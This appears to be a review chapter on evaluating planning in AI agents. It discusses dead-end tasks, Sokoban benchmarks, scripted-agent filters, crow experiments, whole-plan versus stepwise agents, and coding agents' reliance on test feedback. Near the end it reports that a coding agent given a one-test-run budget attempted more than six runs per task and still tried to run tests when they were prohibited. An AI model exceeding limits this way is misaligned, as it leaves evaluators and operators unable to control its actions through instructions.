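Some dead ends are predictable because they follow with certainty from an action and the rules of the task. A replanner avoids these as well as a contingency planner does, so tasks with such dead ends distinguish greedy agents from all planners.

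Other dead ends are uncertain but avoidable, like the climber's fall. A replanner that assumes its actions will go well can end up in one, so these dead ends separate replanners from agents that plan for failure. An agent that climbs down the roof may still have planned several steps ahead, so an evaluator shouldn't count its fall as evidence that it acts greedily.

A language model may call for help without comparing the risks, simply because the other option's description mentions a broken neck. To check, an evaluator can write half of the tasks so that the cautious-sounding action is riskier, for example by making the replacement ladder collapse more often than unaided climbers fall. The agent must also have access to the odds, since otherwise a bad choice may show only that it guessed them wrong.

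### Sokoban

Many researchers use the puzzle game Sokoban because its dead ends are predictable. The player walks around a walled grid and has to move every box onto a marked goal square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the square beyond it is free, but the player can never pull a box.

To push a box, the player must stand on the side opposite the direction it will move. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the player cannot stand where they would need to in order to push it out. If the corner is not a goal square, the puzzle can no longer be solved. This trap is shallow because the problem is visible as soon as the box arrives.

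Deeper traps are just as easy to find. When a box is against a long, straight wall, the player can still push it along the wall but cannot get between the box and the wall to push it away. If there is no goal square along the wall, the player has already lost, even though they may be able to keep pushing the box for many turns.

An evaluator can make a reversible version of any Sokoban puzzle by adding an undo button. Allowing the player to pull boxes would also let them fix mistakes, but it would create solutions that the original puzzle lacks, so the new version might be easier for reasons unrelated to undoing mistakes.

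Not every Sokoban test contains traps. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B) had to write the full list of moves without feedback. Their accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

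Monti and colleagues suggest in their abstract that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but their experiment better supports a simpler explanation, which is that the player miscounts squares. In a corridor, only one direction is useful, and the goal is at the far end, so the player cannot push the box too far. A script that always walks towards the goal would solve every puzzle. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting, and they acknowledge that the corridors test counting and tracking the state rather than full Sokoban with its dead ends.

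A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini wrote a formal description of each puzzle, and a conventional planning program worked out the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, although the program made no planning errors. Only 7 of the 320 attempts produced a description with syntax errors. Most of the other failures came from valid descriptions that did not match the puzzle, often because they gave the wrong corridor length.

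Results on full Sokoban are harder to find. Monti and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, solved about 10–12% of the puzzles. They note that small networks trained only on Sokoban do far better. Researchers have looked inside some of these networks for signs of planning.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, studied how many moves an agent should make before it looks at the board again. In one example, an agent commits to four moves at once (left, left, left, up). It miscounts the pushes, and the third move drives a box into a corner. A version that can choose when to look makes the one risky push, checks the board, and then makes several safe moves in a row. It solves the puzzle using four of its six permitted looks.

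They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to choose how many moves to make before looking again, and compared it with the same model looking at the best fixed interval. Choosing when to look raised success from 45.3% to 60.9% on a sliding puzzle, where every move can be reversed, but only from 32.8% to 35.9% on Sokoban. The percentages fit a test set of 64 puzzles, which would make the gain on Sokoban two puzzles.

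Sokoban's lower scores may not be due to its dead ends, because the two games also have different rules, and the agent could look at the board 15 times in the sliding puzzle but only 6 times in Sokoban. This limit probably explains why the best fixed interval in Sokoban was eight moves, the longest available. Looking after every third move would have allowed only 18 moves in total, too few for many puzzles. An agent with so few looks has to make long runs of moves without checking, even if it knows that a wrong push is permanent.

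Li and colleagues also tested a newer general model, GPT-5.6-Terra, without training it on the puzzles. It solved 57.8% of the Sokoban puzzles when it chose how often to look, and 43.8% with the best of four fixed intervals. The higher score is well above o1-preview's, although the puzzles and conditions were different. On a set of short science tasks, choosing how often to look lowered its success from 58.2% to 46.3%, so it does not reliably check when it needs to. Its Sokoban score suggests that low scores from 2024 are out of date, but finding out how many of its failures came from dead ends would require testing it on a matching version of the puzzles with an undo button.

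### Building traps to order

Sokoban's dead ends come from the game's rules, so the puzzle's designer has little direct control over how tempting each one is. In the trap experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues controlled this by measuring an action's immediate appeal separately from its consequences.

The researchers cut each network of facts down to a part that certainly contained a route to the answer. For every possible first link, they used a scoring rule to rate how promising it looked, then searched the network to find whether the answer was still reachable from there and how long the shortest route was.

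A link counted as a trap if it was among the highest-rated and left the model much worse off than some alternative. Wang and colleagues kept only questions where at least one other first link led to the answer. This requirement makes the traps avoidable, as Little and Thiebaux's third condition does for uncertain tasks.

The trap rates given earlier are averages over three sets of questions, and each method's rate varied by less than nine percentage points between the sets. FLARE, which Wang and colleagues propose, simulates many possible continuations and uses their results to revise its rating of the first step. It took the trap least often of all the methods, on 15–21% of questions depending on the set.

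The greedy method's high rate of falling into traps is partly a result of the design, because the traps are links that score well under the rule it uses to choose. Like a positive control, this rate confirms that the traps work. The lower rate with lookahead is more informative, because it shows that looking a few steps ahead avoids most of the traps, even with the same model and the same scores.

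Every method failed after being forced into a trap, which suggests that most of the traps were dead ends in practice. However, the definition of a trap also includes links that only make the route much longer.

Their second proposition extends the earlier result on greedy choice to beam search, showing why a wider search does not solve the problem. Suppose the search keeps $B$ paths. The proof constructs a case with $B+1$ worthless first steps that each score 1 and one good first step that scores 0. The worthless steps fill all $B$ places, so the search drops the good step before exploring what follows it. The beam search in the experiment kept eight paths, so nine worthless steps would be enough to make it fail.

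The third proposition, also covered earlier, concerns an agent that looks a single step ahead. A further result in the appendix shows how to defeat any planner with a fixed limit. If the planner sees $k$ steps ahead, the proof places each reward at step $k+1$. Both options then look equal, and the planner falls back on its misleading score. In a task of $H$ steps where each reward is worth $R_{\max}$, the planner loses at least

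$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

compared with the best possible plan. The brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps, a planner that sees one step ahead can miss 10 rewards, one that sees four can miss 4, and one that sees nine can miss 2.

An evaluator can use this construction to build traps of any chosen depth, but the two proofs count depth differently. Looking one step ahead covers the first two actions in the third proposition and only the first action in the appendix. Anyone who reports trap depth should state which count they use.

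### Does the experiment show that reasoning is not planning?

Wang and colleagues draw the broad conclusion from these results that step-by-step reasoning differs from planning, and that better reasoning cannot replace explicit search. Part of their evidence is strong, and it shows that the way an agent uses its model matters. Across their combinations of models and agent frameworks, replacing the greedy rule with FLARE raised average accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on each set of questions. A small model with FLARE often beat GPT-4o choosing one step at a time.

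The proofs, however, cover reasoning only because Wang and colleagues define a "reasoning-based policy" as one that chooses greedily. A model that writes "this link looks promising, but nothing beyond it mentions the author's birthplace" is using information about later steps, so the proofs do not apply to it. The choice of models also limits the conclusion, since even the strongest in the main comparison, GPT-4o, lacked the training for long written reasoning that later models have received.

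One result in the same paper counts against the broad conclusion. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. With 200 test tasks, the difference is less than one task. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent has partial lookahead, which undermines a strict divide between reasoning and planning. The comparison is loose because training may also have taught the agent good habits for that particular game.

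A direct test would give a current reasoning model the same networks and traps, with no limit on how much it writes, and count how often its first step is a trap. A rate near the greedy method's 56% would support the claim, while a rate near 20%, like those of the methods that look ahead, would mean that the model's written reasoning avoids traps about as well as explicit search does.

### Filtering tasks with scripted agents

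After seeing how well their replanner did, Yoon and colleagues suggested that future competitions use a replanner when designing problems, to make sure that it does not do well on them. Evaluators can apply the same idea to tests of AI agents:

1. Write each candidate task as a small simulation, with its states, its actions and the probability of every outcome.
2. Run a greedy agent on it, preferably with several different scoring rules.
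3. Run at least two replanners, one that keeps the likeliest outcome and one that considers all outcomes.
4. Use a full solver to calculate the best achievable chance of success.
5. Keep the task if the solver does well and the scripted agents relevant to the question do badly.

For a small task, the solver can work backwards from the goal. Let $V(s)$ be the best possible chance of reaching the goal from state $s$. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

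$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. At a dead end, $V(s)=0$. For the climber, unaided climbing gives 0.6 and calling gives 1, so $V$ is 1 on the roof. The difference between the solver's success rate and a scripted agent's is the most that better planning could add to that agent's score.

Which scripts must fail depends on what the evaluator wants to test. A test of whether an agent looks ahead at all only needs to make the greedy agent fail. The replanner should succeed, because it also plans. A test of whether an agent plans for failure must make the replanners fail as well. The table gives examples, with success rates that follow from each task's rules. The replanner in the table considers only the most likely outcomes and takes the shortest plan.

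| Candidate task | Greedy agent | Replanner | Full solver | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box in a straight corridor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Discard |
| Sokoban puzzle in which the tempting push corners a box | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tests looking ahead |
| Database copy that silently loses rows 5% of the time | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Tests looking ahead |
| Database copy that silently loses rows 50% of the time | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Tests looking ahead and planning for failure |
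| Climber who can call for help | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Tests planning for failure |
| Climber with no one to call | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Discard |

At the original 5% loss rate, detecting the gap between the replanner and the full solver would take a very large number of runs. Raising the loss rate measures the same ability with fewer runs.

The scripts need enough runs to rule out luck, which Yoon and colleagues suspected in Tireworld. A replanner with a 10% risk of reaching a dead end in each run has a 59% chance of avoiding dead ends in all five of five runs, and the evaluator might wrongly discard the task as harmless. Over 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%. For small tasks, the evaluator can avoid the problem by calculating the script's exact success rate.

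If a task is too large for a full solver, the evaluator can build it around a known solution, as Wang and colleagues did by making sure that each network contained a route to the answer. In a software task, running a human-written solution many times can show that success is possible. Yoon and colleagues also tried improving a replanner with a method that takes little computation. The method simulates each available action several times, lets FF-Replan finish from there, and picks the action with the best average result. It did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 Exploding Blocksworld problems. If this modest lookahead raises the score on a large task, the task has dead ends that foresight can avoid.

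A greedy agent fails only because its scores are misleading. If the score for each step reflected its long-term consequences, the same agent would pass every task, and a language model with enough experience of similar tasks may have learned such scores. Passing the filter therefore shows only that greedy agents failed the task with the particular scoring rules the evaluator tried. The evaluator should also rerun the scripts after choosing the tasks and report the new results, because the scripts may have failed some tasks through bad luck during selection, which would make them look worse than they are.

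## Withholding feedback until the plan is complete

A task with dead ends makes errors permanent, but the agent can still see what each action did. An evaluator can also hide those results until the agent has finished planning, so it has nothing to react to. Researchers have used a similar method to study birds. When a piece of meat hangs from a perch on a long string, some crows and parrots pull it up within seconds of first trying. The bird pulls up some string with its bill, steps on the string to hold it in place, and repeats this until it reaches the meat.

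Some researchers credit these birds with insight, meaning that they solve the problem in their heads by imagining the effects of pulling and stepping. Taylor, Medina and colleagues tested a simpler explanation in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (2010). Each pull followed by a step brings the meat closer and keeps it there. If seeing this encourages the bird to repeat the two actions, it can reach the meat quickly without planning beyond the next pull.

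### Hiding the meat from the crows

Taylor and colleagues caught 12 wild New Caledonian crows and divided them into three groups of four. In the restricted version of the task, a string with meat on the end hung through a hole 3 centimetres wide in a plywood board. A crow could see the meat only from directly above the hole, where it is hard to judge whether the meat has moved a few centimetres closer. A crow that had imagined the whole solution should still do well, because it would know what pulling the string and stepping on it would do without watching the meat.

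- The *experienced* crows had ten trials with an ordinary hanging string, then ten with the board.
- The *naive* crows started with the board and had no practice with the ordinary string.
- The *mirror* crows had no practice either, but a mirror near the board could show them the meat from the side.

Three of the four experienced crows got the meat on their first trial with the ordinary string. After their first successful pull and step, they followed 96% of pulls with a step. With the board, this fell to 56%, and they made ten times as many errors, though they still got the meat in an average of 5.5 of the ten trials. They made an error in 9% of attempts when they looked down the hole before pulling and stepping, and in 63% when they did not.

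Only one of the four naive crows got the meat. It first succeeded on its fifth trial and improved gradually after that, which suggests it learned by trial and error. Another naive crow pulled the string 188 times and never stepped on it. Two of the four mirror crows succeeded, each in six of its ten trials, and they pulled and stepped about as efficiently as the experienced crows.

### Why the mirror matters

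Besides blocking the view, the board gave the crows an unfamiliar platform to stand on and a narrow hole to pull the string through, either of which could have made them clumsier. The crows with a mirror had the same platform and hole but could see the meat move. If the mirror restores a crow's performance, the missing view probably caused the failures.

Evaluators can use the same kind of control with software. Suppose an agent's score drops when it has to write its whole plan in an unfamiliar format. The evaluator can keep the format but show the agent the result of each step. If the score stays low, the format may be the problem.

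The mirror result is weak, because two successes out of four is hardly different from one out of four. If three successes fell at random among eight crows, the mirror group would get at least two of them half the time. The mirror also seems to have distracted one crow, which left the board six times after looking at the mirror. One of the successful crows twice got the meat with its back to the mirror.

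The evidence from the experienced crows is stronger, since all four became less efficient and made more errors. But with four birds, the test Taylor and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if every bird gets worse. They describe their findings as inconclusive and call for larger samples.

Hiding feedback can also divide an animal's attention. In an earlier experiment, ravens had to pull a string down from a pivot to raise the meat. Ravens that had never pulled strings failed, and the researchers concluded that these birds did not understand how pulling raised the meat. Taylor and colleagues point out that the ravens had to look up to handle the string and down to see the meat, so they may have missed the effect of their own pulls. Their own experiment had a similar problem, because some crows took their foot off the string to look down the hole. A software agent that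 can't see the results of its actions likewise has to track the current state while it plans, and this extra work may cause it to fail.

### A string that gives no early feedback

In 2012, researchers at the University of Auckland published an experiment in which crows pulled strings attached to meat on a horizontal surface. According to Susan Milius in *Science News*, the strings lay in loops, so the first pulls only took up slack and the meat did not move until the last loop straightened. The crows could see the meat throughout, but their early pulls had no visible effect on it.

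Each crow chose between two strings. One led all the way to a piece of meat, and the other had a visible 10-centimetre gap, according to the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012). *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* explains that a bird that can simulate its pulls should choose the right string more often than chance, without trial and error. None of the crows significantly preferred the connected string, and only one ever got the food. Humans who took the test succeeded.

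The human result shows that the visible information in the strings was enough to solve the problem, but the humans may have relied on a lifetime's experience of string rather than working out the answer on the spot.

The experiment also doesn't show that crows never plan, despite the Royal Society's headline. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave the same species problems in which a crow had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. In ScienceAlert's *these crows can plan three steps ahead to solve problems*, the researchers write that they wanted to distinguish planning in advance from choosing each move after seeing the effects of the last. According to the review *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, the crows planned up to three steps ahead. So an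 agent that depends on feedback for one kind of problem may still plan for another.

### Asking a software agent for the whole plan

A software agent can take a much cleaner version of the test. The evaluator gives it the rules, the starting state and the goal, and asks for a complete list of actions, which a program then carries out and checks. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot arm can pick up a block from the table only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the earlier actions and the final state satisfies the goal. Researchers often write these rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that a program can check any plan automatically.

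The agent needs to know the rules in advance, or it may fail only because it lacks knowledge that feedback would have given it. If actions can have several outcomes, the evaluator should also let the plan contain branches, such as "count the rows, and copy the table again if any are missing". Otherwise even an agent that plans perfectly for contingencies could fail through bad luck.

Evaluators can withhold feedback in several ways, and each leaves the agent with different means of recovery.

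| Condition | What the agent sees | How it can recover from an error |
|---|---|---|
| No observation | Nothing until it has submitted the whole plan | Only by checking the plan in its own reasoning first |
| No success signal | The state after each action, but no message about whether the action helped | By comparing the state with the goal and repairing any error it notices |
| No second attempt | The state after each action | By changing its later actions, if the goal is still reachable |

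A coding agent that has to submit a program without running it is working with no observation. A low score under this condition could mean that the agent looks ahead poorly or loses track of the state partway through its plan. The evaluator can check by showing the agent the state after each action while still withholding success signals. If the score recovers, the agent was probably losing track. Removing second attempts tests something else, because the agent can still see what each action does before choosing the next.

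### When an illegal action ends the attempt

In the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described earlier, agents did much worse when they acted step by step with no second attempt than when they submitted a whole plan. The experiment's design helps explain the difference.

The 50 tasks covered five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering parcels, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten tasks had no solution, and the shortest valid plans for the other 40 ranged from 2 to 63 actions. Agents read each task in ordinary English. A hidden PDDL model determined which actions were allowed and whether a plan reached the goal.

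In the offline condition, the agent submitted one complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. In the online condition, it could inspect the environment, take an action or announce that it had finished. An allowed action returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent had to inspect the environment to see the new state. An action whose preconditions were not met ended the attempt immediately, but a call with a misspelt name returned only an error message.

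This rule was no harsher than the offline one, since a single illegal action also made a written plan fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can always do at least as well as an offline planner, given enough calls. Their proof describes an online agent that copies the offline one:

1. It makes four calls to get the task overview, the list of objects, the rules for each action and the current state.
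2. It runs the offline planner internally on this information, without taking any action.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then announces that it has finished.

Copying an offline plan of $n$ actions takes $4 + n + 1$ calls. Each solvable task allowed 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. The longest task needed 63 actions, so it allowed 189 calls. Copying a plan of that length would take 68 calls, or 131 if the agent also checked the state before every action. The tasks involve no randomness, so the copied plan succeeds online whenever it would have succeeded offline.

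The proof shows what an agent could do with the same model. In practice, all four models did worse online. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed with its best method in each condition.

| Model | Whole plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 |

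These figures are slightly biased towards whole plans because they compare the best of six offline prompting methods with the best of only three online ones. But even with the simplest methods, asking directly for a plan beat the basic step-by-step agent by 5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Why the step-by-step agents did worse

The online agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions included advice to check when unsure. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never checked. Illegal actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks.

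But the offline agents did better without any way to check the state, so the lack of checks can't explain the drop on its own. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is "overconfident commitment", in which the agent commits to one action at a time before it has a complete plan and relies on beliefs about the state that it rarely verifies.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The online agents also had to collect the task description through tool calls and respond with one call at a time, and either could have hurt their planning. An evaluator could separate the causes by having online agents write a complete plan before their first action and leaving everything else unchanged.

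In one version, adding a reviewer, a second call to the same model that approved or rejected each proposed action, didn't help. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The reviewer had only the information the agent already had and could not inspect the state directly, so it probably made many of the same errors about the state.

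The models also rarely recognised unsolvable tasks. Across both conditions, they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%), and more than half of the offline successes came from a single task. An agent that always returns a plan, even when the task has no solution, may not be checking where its plan leads. Evaluators can detect this only if they include some unsolvable tasks.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models not trained for long reasoning, because other researchers had designed the prompting methods for such models. The figures therefore don't measure how current agents perform. A newer model that reasons at length before its first action might show no drop.

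### Step-by-step feedback in Blocksworld

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) found that feedback made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 180 seconds to solve each of 102 Blocksworld problems. It solved 65 (63.7%) when it wrote whole plans, and 68 (66.7%) when it acted one step at a time in a simulator, saw each new state and could start again at any time.

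A difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The whole-plan method solved at least four problems that the step-by-step method failed, so the step-by-step method must have solved at least seven that the whole-plan method failed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur more than half the time. Göbel and colleagues also ran each method only once on each problem.

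The comparison is hard to interpret because the whole-plan method had the advantage of repeated attempts. If a plan was invalid, the researchers discarded it and asked the model for another, without telling it what had gone wrong, until a plan passed or the time ran out. The model needed a median of two attempts on the problems it solved, so it solved at most 32 of the 102 problems (31%) with its first plan. The rest of its successes came from repeated guessing, with a program checking whether each plan was valid.

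The experiment compares step-by-step feedback with repeated blind attempts, so it does not measure how much feedback adds to a single plan. Feedback could add a lot, since 66.7% is more than twice 31%, but the step-by-step agent was also allowed to start again.

The time limit may also have affected the two methods differently. The step-by-step agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem as the whole-plan method, and the harder problems needed plans of a hundred actions or more. It ran out of time on 28 problems and gave up on another six that it judged unsolvable, though the whole-plan method solved four of them.

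Göbel and colleagues offer a different explanation for the small gain. The simulator's feedback showed whether each action was allowed, the new state, and whether the agent had reached the goal, but not whether it was getting closer. A coding agent may receive more specific feedback, such as a failed test that identifies the fault. They suggest that this more informative feedback is why coding agents improve so much, which would mean that step-by-step interaction alone adds little.

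They also suspect the model remembered solutions from its training. Its plans were usually shorter than those of a conventional planner that keeps shortening its plans until time runs out, and feedback did not shorten them further. Blocksworld is very common in published work, and in earlier experiments they cite, models' success fell almost to zero when researchers renamed the actions.

### The Agent Planning Benchmark

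Larger differences appear in tests of everyday tool use. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,109 whole-plan tasks and 900 stepwise tasks. In a whole-plan task, the model had to write out every step and tool call in advance. In a stepwise task, it read the recorded start of an attempt, including the tools' outputs, and predicted the next one to three actions. Another language model graded the answers.

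All 12 models scored higher on the stepwise tasks than on whole plans. GPT-5 scored 77.4% on stepwise tasks and 74.5% on whole plans, while GPT-4o scored 57.6% and 19.5%. Sun and colleagues also report a difference in the same direction on 300 matched cases.

These differences do not measure the value of feedback alone. The recorded beginning already includes some of the choices, leaving the model at most three to make, while a whole plan gives it many more chances to make a mistake. The two scores are also on different scales. If GPT-5 got each decision in a whole plan right 77.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 60% of plans with two decisions, well below its actual 74.5%.

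Every model became less accurate as the number of actions to predict rose from one to three. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better at using the latest observation to choose the next action than at keeping several future actions consistent. The decline alone does not establish this unless accuracy on three actions falls below $p^3$, where $p$ is the accuracy on one action.

In a separate experiment, the models carried out their actions, and Sun and colleagues compared acting directly with writing a full plan first. They ran three models on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. This resembles the test that would help check for overconfident commitment. Writing a plan first improved the score for five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-4o, it raised the ToolSandbox score from 76.3 to 79.2 out of 100 and the average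 reward on τ²-bench from 0.54 to 0.56. These small gains suggest that lacking a full plan was only a minor handicap in those tasks, although it may matter more when an illegal action ends the attempt.

### What a small gain from feedback shows

Results from the experiments with software agents conflict even on which condition is easier. GPT-4o did much better with whole plans in one experiment and much better on stepwise tasks in another. The table shows how differently the comparisons were set up.

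| Experiment | Model | Whole plan | Stepwise | Other differences between the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | The stepwise agent had to ask for the task details and each new state. |
| Göbel and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.7% | 66.7% | The whole-plan method could try again until time ran out. |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | The stepwise tasks supplied the beginning of the solution and asked for at most three actions. |

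When the results of actions are certain, a planner that knows the rules exactly gains little from feedback, and it should also score high on whole plans. If an agent gains little from feedback but scores low on whole plans, either the feedback was not useful or the agent failed to use it.

An evaluator can test whether the feedback is informative enough by adding information to it. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after every action. If the agent's score then rises sharply, the original feedback contained too little information. The evaluator can also run a scripted agent that only reacts to feedback. If the script does no better with the original feedback than without it, that feedback contains too little information to show whether other agents depend on reacting.

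An agent may score high on whole plans, and gain nothing from feedback, without planning ahead. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up solves every ordinary Blocksworld problem. A script that follows this routine scores 100% with or without feedback. It has to track where the blocks are, but it never looks ahead to compare possible moves. To exclude such routines, the evaluator can withhold feedback on tasks where the obvious first move leads to a dead end, such as a Sokoban puzzle in which that move traps a box in a corner.

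## Hidden tests and single submissions for coding agents

An evaluator can hide results from an agent in Blocksworld by asking for the whole plan in advance. Withholding feedback from a coding agent is harder because programming tools provide so much of it. A compiler shows the faulty line within seconds, and a failed test shows which input broke the program. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files, lets the agent undo almost any bad edit. An agent can therefore write something plausible, run it and fix whatever breaks.

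Agents use test feedback heavily. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents repairing SWE-bench bugs and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The average ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one agent framework to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another.

In bug-repair benchmarks, an agent can undo nearly every mistake before it submits, because version control can restore the files it tracks and the tasks rarely involve anything else.

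### Two readings of small gains from search

If coding agents often start with the wrong approach, a program that tries several approaches and keeps the best should raise their scores a good deal. *SWE-Search* (2024), an early attempt at this, applied Monte Carlo tree search (the family of methods that includes UCT) to software agents.

Smaller models can gain a lot from choosing among attempts. *SWE-World* (2026), from February, reports that picking the best of eight attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), from April, reports smaller gains from picking among 32 attempts, up to 7.9% for its smaller models and 4.5% for its 32-billion-parameter model. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from October, describes a nine-billion-parameter model that saves snapshots of the repository in a tree as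 it works and chooses which one to resume. It solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified, against 43.3% and 45.2% for two versions of a system without the tree. Part of that gain may come from tidier input, because the tree also keeps failed attempts out of the text the model reads.

Nemotron 3.5 Super, which solves about half of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, gained less on bug repair. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from October, reports that running several agents in parallel and having the model check their answers added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 1.9 on its multilingual counterpart and 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro. But it added 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks, and 9.9 on DeepSWE, another software benchmark. The model had five attempts per task on those two benchmarks and three on the others, which may explain part of the difference.

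Yao's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), tested agents on writing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. GPT-5.4, working in a plain loop of writing and checking, solved 95.0% of 423 tasks within 50 model calls. Tree search solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest ones.

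Two other papers compare one kind of search with another, so neither measures what search adds to a single attempt. *SWE-Replay* (January 2026) reports a method that solves more tasks than repeating the attempt, at up to 17.4% lower cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (February 2026) tested elaborate systems that improve programs over many generations and found that two simple baselines matched or beat them in every domain.

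So the finding that search adds little to strong coding agents holds for some bug-repair and proof-writing benchmarks, but not for coding in general. Where it does hold, there are two ways to read it:

- On the *planning reading*, strong agents already compare alternatives in their own reasoning before they edit anything, so an outside search repeats work they have done.
- On the *feedback reading*, planning is unnecessary. An agent that finds the right fix on its third test run would score no higher if it had foreseen the fix.

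Most of these searches make real attempts and then choose between them, and the tree in *TreeFlex* works only if the repository can be restored. They are organised trial and error rather than internal planning, so a small gain shows that more trial and error adds little, but not whether more foresight would help.

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (October 2026) comes closer to testing foresight. Its system, DeskCheck, makes an agent work through what the code will do at each stage of a repair. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, the share of solved tasks rose from 61% to 68% when the agent also had to reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. This suggests that agents don't do all the useful reasoning of this kind unprompted. However, the reasoning led to better tests, so it improved the agent's feedback as well as its foresight.

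Taking feedback away should separate the two readings, because only the feedback reading predicts a sharp fall in the agent's score.

### Four levels of feedback

A coding agent can still get feedback when the grading tests are hidden. On SWE-bench, the agent never sees the tests that decide its score, but it can run the project's existing tests and write as many new ones as it likes. An evaluator needs to state which of four levels of feedback the agent had.

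| Level | What the agent can do | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | Read and edit files | Only what it works out by reasoning |
| Execution without tests | Compile and run the program | Whether the program crashes and what it outputs |
| Self-written tests | Also write and run its own checks | Whether the code does what the agent thinks the task requires |
| Hidden-test results | Also submit, see the result and try again | Whether the code does what the evaluator requires |

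A project's visible tests fall between the last two levels, because somebody else wrote them but they may not cover the new task.

It is hard to let an agent run code without also letting it write its own tests, because any script that prints a value lets the agent compare that value with what it expected. Chen and colleagues found that agents mostly use their test files this way. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and only 5 that check one automatically. When Chen and colleagues told two other models not to create test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer of 500 tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Neither difference was significant, but both models could still run existing tests and short commands. To allow execution without tests, an evaluator could provide a tool that runs the program only on a few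 fixed inputs.

Telling an agent to limit its test runs does not ensure that it will. When Lin and colleagues gave Claude Code a budget of one test run, it attempted more than six per task. When they prohibited test runs, it still attempted about 0.8 per task, although missing software blocked some of these and fewer than 0.4 per task returned a usable result. Evaluators should block the test commands and record any attempts to use them.

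### Repairing bugs without running code

Lin and colleagues ran three agents with and without execution on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | No execution | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
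| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

Claude Code and Codex lost an average of 1.25 percentage points without execution. In a stricter version that blocked its test commands, Claude Code scored 63% instead of 67% on the Verified tasks. None of the differences in the table is significant, but with 100 tasks per row the experiment could easily miss a drop of a few points. OpenCode's scores were close to zero even with execution, so they provide little evidence about the effect of removing it.

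These results are strong evidence against the view that agents depend on trial and error for this kind of bug. An agent that did should have lost far more than one or two points.

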